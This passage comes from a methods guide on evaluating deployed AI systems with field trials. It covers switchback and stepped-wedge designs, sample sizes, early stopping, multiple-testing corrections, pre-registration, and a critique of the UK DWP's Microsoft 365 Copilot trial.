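The paired coin toss is a good default. It loses some precision but protects against a hidden cycle and supports a permutation test. If weekdays differ greatly, the evaluator can pair each day with the same day of the following week. A separate toss for every day risks an unbalanced schedule. Over ten Mondays, for example, one controller would get at least seven about a third of the time.

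Hu randomises the length of the blocks instead of their order. After each switch, the system is unlikely to switch again until the previous condition's effects have faded, then much more likely to. The conditions still alternate, but not at regular intervals that could line up with a daily cycle. Compared with tossing a coin for each fixed-length block, this reduces the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32%, which makes the typical error about 18% smaller. These reductions apply to long trials with the least favourable pattern of outcomes, so an ordinary trial may gain less. The schedule may also be awkward for a building whose operators can only change controllers at midnight.

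### Counting usable blocks

Liu and Zhong give the example of a ride-hailing trial of 20,000 requests, divided into 20 blocks of 1,000, with a coin toss deciding each block's fare. The trial has only 20 independent assignments. An ordinary permutation test is also invalid if an earlier fare still affects where the drivers are. Shuffling the blocks would require knowing what would have happened after other mixtures of old and new fares, which can't be inferred from the hypothesis that the new fare makes no difference overall.

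Their solution has four steps:

1. Before the trial, group neighbouring blocks into sections longer than the carryover.
2. After the trial, keep only the sections that happened to get the same condition throughout.
3. Drop the start of each section, where carryover could still matter.
4. Reassign each remaining section as a whole, many times, and compare the real difference with the results.

With a fair coin, each usable section doubles the number of possible assignments. Five sections give 32 assignments, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031. Four sections can't produce a p-value below 0.05, and a two-sided test usually needs six.

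The requirement can leave a large trial with little usable data. In one of Liu and Zhong's designs, 300,000 requests are split into 300 blocks, but carryover could last for 5,000 requests, so each section needs six blocks. A section is usable only if all six coin tosses agree, which happens once in 32 times. On average, only 1.6 of the 50 sections are usable, and the chance of getting fewer than five is 98%. It is better to make each block longer than the carryover from the start. The cooling plant's 60 daily blocks, with two hours dropped from each, would all be usable.

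### Several sites switching separately

An owner with several buildings can run a switchback in each. If all the buildings switch together, a heatwave on one of the AI controller's days affects every building's result in the same way. It is better to use the AI controller in half the buildings on any given day, and in each building on half the days. Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025) developed this double balance for online shops, where the units are products, in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*. In simulations and real shop data, the design gave much more precise estimates than assigning each product once, or tossing a separate coin for every product and period.

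Their analysis calculates one effect for each unit and takes the standard error from the spread of those effects. With six buildings, it would give six estimates of savings and a t-test with 5 degrees of freedom, however many days the trial lasts.

When there are few sites, one unusual site can leave randomly drawn groups unbalanced. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Paris region, which is much larger than the other regions of France. In the paper's design, a computer draws an assignment for each period, checks whether the two groups had similar recent results, and draws again if they did not. Because each assignment depends on earlier results, the usual standard error formulas do not apply, and the analyst needs methods that follow the same procedure. If a site's condition in one period affects its results in the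 next, the computer draws separately among sites that had the system on in the previous period and sites that had it off. The comparison then uses sites that kept the same condition for two consecutive periods.

### When a system can't be switched off again

Switching a system on and off at random can underestimate its effect when people keep what they learn from it. A support worker who has picked up better replies from an assistant will use them on the days without it, so the "off" days improve too. Dropping the first few hours of data after each switch doesn't help, because this carryover may never end. Other people, like the developers who turned down METR's trial, can't or won't go back to working without the system. A hospital that has retrained its staff and stopped using its old forms can't bring them back for randomly chosen days.

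Some effects are too slow for this kind of trial to detect. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as minerals and dirt build up, so a controller that runs them harder might save energy every day of a three-month trial and still shorten their life.

In such cases the evaluator can randomise when each site starts. In a stepped-wedge rollout, every site begins without the system, and at each step one or more randomly chosen sites switch to it permanently, until all of them have it. The support centre's staged rollout worked the same way, except that managers and trainers decided the order instead of a random draw.

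Suppose six clinics get an AI scribe, one each month, after a first month in which none has it. In the third month, two clinics have the scribe and four are waiting. A busy flu season or a new billing rule would affect both groups, so comparing them separates the scribe's effect from that of calendar time. The analyst can use the same regression as in the support centre, with clinics in place of workers. The first and last months contribute only indirectly to the estimate, because either no clinic or every clinic has the scribe.

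The necessary number of sites depends on how much each clinic's monthly average varies for reasons of its own. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1 minute per visit and is independent from month to month, the design gives:

| Clinics, one starting each month | Months | Standard error of the saving (minutes) | Saving detected 80% of the time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.82 | 2.3 |
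| 6 | 7 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 21 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic for the smallest trials, where the threshold for t is higher, and for clinics whose good or bad spells last several months. A permutation test shuffles the order in which the clinics started. Three clinics have only six possible orders, so the p-value can't fall below 0.17. Four clinics have 24 orders, which lowers the minimum to 0.042, and six have 720. About six sites is therefore a sensible minimum for detecting a large effect, and ten or more for a modest one.

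The model assumes that the scribe's whole effect appears at once. If doctors keep improving for months, the estimate can be too low, as in any staged rollout. The usual remedy is to use only clinics that are still waiting as controls, but this leaves few or none in the last few months. To measure an effect that takes six months to develop, some clinics must have had the scribe for six months while several others are still waiting. With only six clinics, that means leaving two months or more between steps, or starting several clinics together and making the rest wait longer.

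## Setting the length, the stopping rule and the outcomes in advance

A well-designed trial can still mislead if it is too small, or if the evaluator decides when to stop and what to report after seeing the results.

### How large the trial needs to be

The power of a trial is its chance of giving a significant result when the system has a true effect of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. At the 5% threshold, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true effect therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

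The difference between two groups of n independent observations with variance s² has a standard error of s√(2/n). Setting 2.8 times this equal to the effect and solving for n gives 15.7 × variance / effect². Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, use the rounded version:

observations per group ≈ 16 × variance / effect²

To detect a saving of 1 minute at the support desk, where the variance is 400, the manager needs 16 × 400 / 1² = 6,400 independent tickets per group. Her 10,000 tickets per group would be more than enough if they were independent. With the design effect of 25.95, she needs about 166,000 tickets per group, or 333 people closing 500 tickets each.

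A person's average has a variance of 20 from lasting differences between people, plus 380/m from the m tickets she closes. The number of people per group is therefore 16 × (20 + 380/m):

| Tickets per person | People per group | Tickets per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 442 | 22,100 |
| 100 | 381 | 38,100 |
| 500 | 333 | 166,500 |
| 1,000 | 327 | 327,000 |
| unlimited | 320 | unlimited |

Collecting more tickets from the same people helps very little, but a trial with a third more staff could finish in a tenth of the time. With the original 20 people per group, the trial can reliably detect only savings of about 4 minutes or more.

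Few companies have 666 support staff, but a better design can reduce the number needed. If the manager compares each person's change from the previous year, and people's usual speeds stay constant, the variance falls from 20.76 to 1.52 and she needs 25 people per group. If software randomly decides whether staff can use the assistant on each ticket, 6,400 tickets per condition are enough, and 26 people could close them all. This works only if staff don't apply what they learn from the assistant to tickets they handle without it.

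The same arithmetic sets the length of a switchback trial. In the 60-day test of the cooling plant, daily alternation gave a standard error of 5.3 kWh per hour. To detect a saving of 8 kWh, the operator needs a standard error of 8/2.8 = 2.9, which takes about 206 days, or about 292 if a coin toss decides the order within each pair of days. She should round up to whole weeks, and run the trial for longer if the effect takes time to settle. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a Microsoft test of a prompt that encouraged people to add a favourite site to their browser's start page. Clicks on those sites rose by 2.07%, but the gain came entirely from the visit in which people saw the prompt.

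The effect in the formula should be the smallest one that would change the decision, as long as it is realistic. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn against taking this effect from a small pilot, because promising pilots tend to overestimate it. Noisier outcomes need larger trials. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026), eight website tests with a median of 2.4 million users still had too little power to measure effects on revenue or purchases.

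### Exaggerated effects in small trials

Suppose the assistant really saves 1 minute, and the manager runs the trial with 20 people per group and no earlier records. The standard error is 1.44 minutes, so a significant result requires an estimated difference of at least 1.96 × 1.44 = 2.8 minutes in either direction, which has about an 11% chance of occurring. Significant estimates average about 3.5 minutes in size, three and a half times the true saving, and about 4% of them wrongly indicate that the assistant slows people down.

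Statistically significant estimates overstate the true effect on average, by a factor that Gelman and Carlin call the exaggeration ratio. This ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it rises steeply once power falls below 50%.

A marketing study published in 2023 reported, from 919 visits, that rounding the corners of a website's buttons increased the click-through rate by 55% (p = 0.037). Kohavi and colleagues repeated the test on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them significant. If the true increase were 2%, the original study would have had about 3% power, and a significant result would have exaggerated the effect by a factor of about 28 on average.

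Some evaluators calculate power after the trial, using the effect they observed. This "observed power" is only the p-value in another form, and a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, discuss a website test with 157 visitors that was published with a claimed observed power of 97%. The test's power to detect a 10% improvement, which would be large for a website, was about 3%.

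Low power also means that a larger share of the significant results are false. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculate that if 10% of the changes a company tests are real improvements, 22% of its significant improvements are false at 80% power, and 53% at 20% power.

### Looking at the results before the end

Suppose the manager checks the results once a month and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. If the assistant has no effect, every check is another chance for a false positive, and stopping prevents later data from correcting it. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, five equally spaced looks raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 14.2%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each look includes the earlier data. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives 19.4% for ten looks and 32% for fifty, so checking a dashboard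 every working day is a serious problem.

In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial in which both groups had a true success rate of 30%. When each group had 143 people, one had 45 successes and the other had 29, which gave p = 0.042. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 successes, but p had risen to 0.212.

Extending a disappointing trial is the same error. If the manager doubles the length of every non-significant trial and tests again, her false-positive rate is about 8%. Dmitriev and colleagues say that stopping trials early and extending them are both very common mistakes. Aswani and colleagues warn against repeating the analysis as new energy data arrive from a building.

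Group-sequential limits allow a fixed number of looks by requiring stronger evidence at each. These are the p-values needed to stop a trial with five equally spaced looks, if the overall false-positive rate is to stay at 5%:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's limits make it easier to stop early, but they require a maximum sample about 23% larger to keep 80% power. O'Brien-Fleming limits add only about 3%, so they suit most deployments, where the main reason for checking results early is to catch a very large effect. Stopping because the system clearly isn't working does not raise the false-positive rate, although it can miss an effect that would have appeared later.

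If the evaluator can't fix the dates of the looks, she can use an alpha-spending function. This sets how much of the 5% false-positive rate she may use by the time the trial has gathered a given share of its information. The method is valid only if the results don't influence when she looks. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a stroke treatment that planned looks after 25%, 50% and 75% of its 690 patients. At the first look p was 0.004, below the limit of 0.0125, and the trial stopped.

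The usual limits assume that each batch of data is independent of the earlier ones, but at the support desk the same people supply every batch. The manager should therefore treat the person as the unit in every interim analysis, and measure progress by the precision of the estimate (one divided by its variance), not by the number of tickets. If each person closes 20 tickets a week for 25 weeks, the first week supplies 4% of the tickets but 53% of the final precision.

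An ordinary confidence interval is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment of the trial, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true effect. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains, researchers can therefore watch the intervals as data arrive and stop whenever they like.

The intervals are wider, partly because they have to remain valid however long the trial runs. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) narrows them by giving up validity after a fixed end date. In its simplest version, an evaluator who watches continuously from the first tenth of the planned data to the end uses about 2.84 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, which makes the interval 45% wider.

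Claims that a commercial dashboard's p-values remain valid under constant monitoring need checking. In one of the button tests, the testing platform's always-valid p-value was 0.08, while the ordinary test gave 0.20. A p-value that allows for constant monitoring should normally be the larger one. The supplier explained that its software resets its statistics when it detects seasonal changes.

### Several outcomes

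If a system has no effect and an evaluator tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Outcomes in one organisation are usually correlated, which lowers this chance, but many evaluations have far more than ten outcomes. Most Microsoft teams calculate hundreds for each test, according to Dmitriev and colleagues. In one test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a key measure of user satisfaction improved with p = 0.029. The team repeated the test with twice the traffic, and the improvement was no longer significant.

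The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of outcomes. Holm's method sorts the p-values and relaxes the threshold step by step. With four outcomes, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05, and the analyst stops at the first failure. Suppose the support desk's results are:

| Outcome | p | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
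| Minutes per ticket | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Tickets reopened | 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 |
| Customer rating | 0.02 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Tickets passed to a manager | 0.30 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |

One effect is significant under Bonferroni and three are under Holm. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even when outcomes are correlated, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity.

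Either correction reduces power. With ten outcomes the Bonferroni limit is 0.005, and keeping 80% power for each outcome takes about 70% more data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a limit of 0.005 for any new claim about the impact of AI, which is sensible for a surprising claim but hard to meet for an organisation with few sites.

If the evaluator names one primary outcome, she can test it at the full 5% significance level. She can still report the others, either with Holm's correction or as ideas for the next trial. But a poor choice wastes the trial, for instance if she chooses speed and the assistant improves only the answers. One compromise, from a University of Texas at Austin guide, is to reserve 4% for planned tests and 1% for patterns the analyst notices later. The correction has to count every test the analyst ran, including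 those she doesn't report.

Statistical correction makes real harm harder to detect, so the manager should leave measures of harm uncorrected and investigate any warning.

### The written plan

A plan that leaves choices open gives the analyst room to pick the most favourable result. Wilder and Zhou say that researchers should publicly register the sample size, eligibility criteria and analysis before collecting data. For a deployed AI system, the plan should state:

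- the unit of analysis, how many units the trial will have, and the effect it can detect with 80% power
- the primary outcome and exactly how the organisation records it
- the estimator, including any adjustments and the method for the standard error
- the end date, any interim looks and their limits
- which records the analyst will exclude, and how she will treat unfinished tasks
- what happens if the model, prompt or surrounding software changes.

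Exclusions can bias a comparison when the system can affect who meets the criteria. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test on the MSN home page that increased the number of images in a slide show from 12 to 16. Engagement seemed to fall, because some people clicked through so many images that the software classified them as bots and removed them. After correcting the filter, the team found that engagement had risen substantially. Exclusions should therefore depend on facts from before the assignment, such as a person's job or start date.

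*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) tested GeoMatch, a tool that recommends a Swiss canton for each refugee. The researchers registered their plan in March 2023, three years after the trial began but before they received the employment data. The plan named the primary outcome (the proportion of three years spent in work) and the regression they would use. It also specified an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, even if officials ignored the recommendation. Registering late is acceptable when nobody has seen the outcomes, though registering before the start also fixes in advance how participants are chosen.

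The registered analysis for *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used experts' ratings of doctors' treatment choices, but the researchers emphasised how often doctors chose the best treatment because it was easier to interpret. They disclosed the change, put the original analysis in a supplement and reported that it showed similar patterns of significance. Without a registered plan, readers could not have known about the switch.

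*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) randomised courses in three waves, and instructors chose their outcome measures before learning which group they were in. An amendment in August 2025 specified the statistical model in detail, but the first wave's term was already over, so the plan is strongest for the two later waves. The researchers also excluded some courses whose curriculum or instructor changed unexpectedly, which is safe only if the AI tools did not cause those changes.

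Companies often say they can't publish a plan because it would reveal confidential figures such as traffic. Kohavi and colleagues had this problem with the button tests, but they published the effect size they were looking for and agreed the duration with each company before starting. For an internal trial, a time-stamped plan kept by someone outside the project team would serve the same purpose.

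### Updates during the trial

A supplier may replace the model behind an assistant halfway through a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to pin the version, keeping it fixed for the whole trial. This gives the clearest result, but the version may be obsolete by the time the trial ends, and some suppliers don't allow pinning. Researchers can instead define the system under test as the product with its normal updates, and record the date and content of each update. With a concurrent control, the result is then an average over versions, as in the BCOOLER trial. For example, if the assistant saves 1 minute before an update and 3 minutes after it, and the update comes halfway through the trial, the average saving is 2 minutes.

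The team should not restart the trial or discard earlier data because a better version of the system has arrived, unless the plan allowed this in advance. Otherwise the team can keep restarting until a result looks good. An urgent safety fix is a fair exception, but the evaluator should then report the results from before and after the fix separately.

The trial will rarely show whether the update helped. If the update comes halfway through and the two halves are independent, the estimated change in the assistant's effect has twice the standard error of the overall estimate. A trial just large enough to detect a 1-minute saving can then reliably detect a change between versions only if it is 2 minutes or more.

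A good result for one version may not apply to the next. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis is evidence only for the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that it tested. A company that changes models every few months can keep a small, randomly chosen group on the previous version after each change, so that every update has a concurrent control.

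## Judging a published evaluation

Readers of a published evaluation can ask how much its faults are likely to have inflated the result. The broadest evidence on this comes from building control.

### A review of 206 building tests

*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers that describe 206 tests of controllers in real buildings. Some controllers used a model of the building to plan ahead, and others used reinforcement learning. The reviewers searched Google Scholar, Scopus and publishers' databases for peer-reviewed papers, and left out theses, white papers and technical reports. For 45 papers they had to ask the original researchers for missing details, and 26 of the 32 people they contacted replied.

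They then kept only the tests that met three conditions:

- The researchers compared the new controller with measured energy use under the old one, not with a computer simulation of it.
- The controller ran a whole building of at least 100 square metres, or a part larger than 1,000 square metres.
- The test lasted at least seven days.

Of the 104 papers, only 30, with 53 tests between them, passed. The other 74, or 71%, used protocols that the reviewers consider potentially unreliable. Just 9% of all the papers gave confidence intervals.

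Tests with weaker protocols generally reported larger energy savings:

| Buildings | Weaker protocol | Savings | Stronger protocol | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Simulated baseline | 23% (14 tests) | Measured baseline | 17% (66 tests) |
| Residential | Simulated baseline | 34% (4 tests) | Measured baseline | 23% (29 tests) |
| Commercial | Part of a building | 27% (40 tests) | Whole building | 13% (26 tests) |
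| Commercial | Under 7 days | 41% (4 tests) | 7 days or more | 15% (24 tests) |

These averages weight each test by its duration, so a year-long test counts 52 times as much as a week-long one.

Khabbazi and colleagues infer that weak protocols exaggerate savings, and they offer a physical explanation for two of the gaps. A controller that runs part of a building can draw heat from the rest, as in the Indiana simulation. A controller that lets a building cool also uses heat stored in its walls and floors, which the old controller then has to replace. This carryover would matter little in a month-long test but could account for most of the saving in a three-day test.

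The figures are weaker evidence for the inference than they appear in the table. The 41% average comes from four tests. The review lists a five-day test in an Illinois office building that reported savings of 60% to 85%, and if that is one of the four, it probably accounts for much of the average.

Most short tests also had another weakness. Of the 82 that lasted under a week, only 13 were left after the reviewers removed tests with simulated baselines or in small spaces. The comparison between parts of buildings and whole buildings did not hold duration constant, so some of the gap between 27% and 13% may come from test length rather than heat flowing between rooms.

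That comparison is the only one in the table with a reported significance test (p = 0.004). The reviewers used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares each of the 40 tests in one group with each of the 26 in the other. In 738 of the 1,040 pairs (71%), the test in part of a building reported the larger saving. The calculation assumes 66 independent tests, but the 80 commercial papers describe 154 tests, an average of 1.9 per paper. If tests in the same paper had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be about 1.5 and p would be roughly 0.02. If they were perfectly correlated, p would be about 0.04, or higher if a few papers supplied many of the tests.

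Separate papers can also report tests in the same building. Four of the 24 residential papers describe tests in a residential module of the same kind of demonstration building in Dübendorf, Switzerland. The gap between parts and whole buildings is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than p = 0.004 implies.

Selective publication could produce the same pattern without any heat storage. A team can drop a disappointing three-day test and try again, but a team that has spent a year on a test will probably publish the result either way. Short tests are also noisier, so those that look good enough to publish overstate the saving by more. Either explanation is a reason to distrust a large saving from a four-day test. Discarding the first few days of data would help only with stored heat, and selective publication would remain a problem unless researchers registered their tests in advance.

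A test can pass the three filters and still be unsound. The house-heating trial in Indiana would pass, although its learning controller ran in a different winter from most of its baseline and kept the house colder. BCOOLER's trials would also pass, although they had no confidence interval.

The tests that passed had average energy savings of 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings, but individual results ranged from −0.4% to 60.4%. The average cost saving in commercial buildings, from only six tests, was 13% when weighted by test duration and 21% without that weighting. A year-long test at a Californian convenience store, which saved 11.7%, probably dominates the weighted average. Only 13 of the 104 papers give any information about the cost or labour of deploying and maintaining the controllers. One deployment in an office building took 239 person-days, so a real saving may not cover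 the cost of deployment.

### Six questions to ask

The same few questions apply to a claim about any AI system. They are best asked in this order, because a narrow confidence interval doesn't correct a flawed comparison.

1. What did the evaluators compare? Ask for the average outcome in each group, before and after the system arrived. If the claim is only a percentage, or an average of users' own estimates of the time they saved, there may be no comparison group.
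2. What did they assign, and how many? Ask for the number of people, sites or blocks of time under each condition, and for who decided which ones got the system. A claim that counts only tickets, prompts or hourly readings may rest on very few units.
3. What else changed? Ask for the change over the same period where the system was absent, and for the share of each group that finished the trial. A report without dates or response rates leaves this open.
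4. How did they handle dependence? Ask for the number of clusters behind the standard error or, for a single series, the effective sample size. A t-test or ANOVA on thousands of records, with no mention of clustering or autocorrelation, suggests that nobody allowed for it.
5. How did they choose the end date? Ask for the planned sample size or duration, and for the number of times anyone checked the results. An unexplained length, such as 19 days, is a warning.
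6. What interval did they report? Ask for a 95% confidence interval for the difference, in minutes or kilowatt-hours. The word "significant" or a p-value alone doesn't tell the reader how small the effect could be.

### A trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software that drafts emails, summarises documents and writes up meetings. The UK's welfare ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), gave it to 3,549 office staff between October 2024 and March 2025. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports as its main result that users saved an average of 19 minutes a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 22.

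The trial is worth examining because it had a comparison group. An earlier UK government experiment with 20,000 staff across many departments had none, and its figure of 26 minutes saved per day came from the users' own estimates.

#### What the evaluators compared

The evaluators surveyed each group once. In February 2025, 1,713 staff with a licence reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. In March, 2,535 staff without a licence did the same. After adjusting for characteristics such as job and age, the evaluators treated the difference between the groups as the time that Copilot saved. They published this difference but not the two averages, so a reader can't tell whether 19 minutes is a tenth or half of the time these tasks take.

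The 19 minutes is an average saving per task, not a daily total. The evaluators' estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for writing up meetings to 26 for searching. They average 19.4 minutes and add up to 155 minutes a day.

An average total of 155 minutes saved a day is hard to believe. When the evaluators asked users how much time Copilot saved them, 30% chose more than an hour a day, 33% chose 30 to 60 minutes and 27% chose less than 30. For the average to reach 155 minutes, the 30% who chose more than an hour would each have to save about seven hours a day. The true total would be lower if the figure for each task covered only people who do that task, but the evaluators do not explain how they counted everyone else. The 19 minutes is also an average per task, while the 26 minutes from the cross-government experiment is a total, so the difference between them does not show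 that adding a comparison group reduced the estimate.

The evaluators introduced another error when they converted answers into minutes. Staff chose from six time bands, and the evaluators recorded the bottom of each band, so "15 to 30 minutes" became 15. This can exaggerate the difference between two times, even though neither is rounded up. If a user spends 29 minutes on email and a non-user spends 31, the recorded times are 15 and 30, and a gap of 2 minutes becomes 15.

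#### Who got the licences

The unit of assignment was the person, and the evaluation covered many people. But the department gave out licences first-come, first-served, often after a manager or colleague had nominated someone. To make the groups more alike, the evaluators drew a random comparison sample of non-users, matched to the licence holders' grades and business areas.

This worked fairly well for job characteristics and age, but badly for earlier experience with AI and initial interest in Copilot. The evaluators measured the imbalance with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.16 or less for grade, directorate, job role and age, but 0.34 for earlier experience and 0.48 for initial interest.

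The estimated saving depends heavily on how the analysis deals with this:

| Adjusted for | Saving per task (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 7 to 12 |
| Business area, grade, gender, age, job and health | 11 | 9 to 14 |
| The same, plus interest in AI | 19 | 17 to 22 |
| The same, plus experience with AI tools | 19 | 17 to 22 |

The evaluators consider 19 minutes more accurate because people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, and they may be right. But users answered the question about their initial interest after having Copilot for up to four months, and those who liked it may have remembered being keener than they were. The adjustment would then match them with non-users who really were keen from the start, perhaps because their jobs involve more reading and writing. Those non-users would report more time on the tasks. The evaluators acknowledge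 that using Copilot may have affected these answers, but still base their conclusions on the model that uses them.

They chose that model before collecting any data, so they did not pick it for its result. But one adjustment changed the estimate by 8 minutes, about three times the margin of error around either figure.

#### What else differed

Without a survey from before the trial, nobody can tell whether the two groups already differed in October. The surveys also took place in different fortnights, so any seasonal work in March, such as preparing for the end of the financial year, would affect only the non-users' answers.

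The response rate was 48% among licence holders and 27% in the comparison group. If the licence holders who didn't reply had saved nothing, the average saving across all of them would be about 9 minutes per task instead of 19. Users also had a reason to overstate their savings, because the same survey asked whether they wanted to keep their licences after March, and 77% said they were extremely interested in doing so.

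#### Dependence, timing and the interval

The evaluators used seemingly unrelated regression, which allows for correlation between one person's answers to different questions but not between the answers of colleagues, who share managers and workloads and often recruited one another to the trial. That hardly matters here, because even for the unadjusted saving of 10 minutes, clustering would have to multiply the variance by about 16 before the result stopped being significant. At an intraclass correlation of 0.05, that would take teams of about 300 respondents in which everyone had the same licence status.

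The trial does well on timing. It had a fixed term, and the analysis plan listed eleven tests, one for each of the three main outcomes and one for each task. The Bonferroni correction set the threshold for each test at 0.0045. The weakest result, the 9 minutes saved on meetings, has an interval of 5 to 13 and so a p-value of roughly 0.00001.

The evaluators also reported an interval for every estimate, but these intervals cover only chance differences between samples of respondents. They leave out errors from self-selection, missing replies and time bands, which are probably much larger.

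Similar doubts apply to job satisfaction, because contented staff may be more likely to volunteer for trials. Users scored 0.67 points higher on a seven-point scale, and adjusting for interest in AI and experience with it reduced this gap to 0.56 points. The same adjustment increased the estimated time saving, so the bias may run in different directions for different outcomes.

#### What the trial establishes

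The survey is good evidence that most licence holders who replied used Copilot daily (65%) and were satisfied with it (95%). They also reported spending less time on routine tasks than the non-users who replied, and the difference was larger than chance would explain. The survey doesn't establish whether Copilot caused the difference, how many minutes a day it saved, or whether staff who didn't volunteer would benefit. Frontline staff, such as those in job centres, took no part.

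Time savings do not necessarily mean that a department gets more done. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found small time savings on most uses but no evidence that they had improved productivity.

### What a lottery would have added

The department could have fixed the largest problem by assigning start dates at random. It could have registered volunteers in September, then given half of them licences in October and the rest in January. Surveying both halves in September and December would have compared equally keen people over the same weeks. The September survey would also have recorded each person's initial interest, so the evaluators would not have needed to ask people to remember it.

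The department had enough staff for such a trial. The unadjusted interval implies that the recorded time per task has a standard deviation of roughly 40 minutes between people. If 48% of each half had replied, there would have been about 850 people per group, and the standard error of the difference would have been 40 × √(2/850), or about 1.9 minutes. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a saving of about 5.4 minutes per task, which is little more than half of the smallest estimate in the table. Subtracting each person's September answer could have allowed it to detect an even smaller saving.

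According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, the UK's tax authority allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random, so random allocation was evidently practical in a large department. The authority estimated that users saved 2–3% of their working week, or about an hour. The estimate relied on users' own reports, adjusted for uneven use and survey-response bias.

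A lottery would not have made self-reports accurate, because people know whether they have the tool, and those still waiting for it might exaggerate how long their work takes. The department could have added an outcome from its own systems, such as how soon after a meeting its notes were circulated. A lottery among volunteers would also have measured the tool's effect only on people who wanted it. To learn about other staff, the department would have needed to offer some licences to people who had not asked for one, as the Department for Business and Trade did in its pilot. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that 30% of that pilot's 1,000 licences went to randomly chosen staff.
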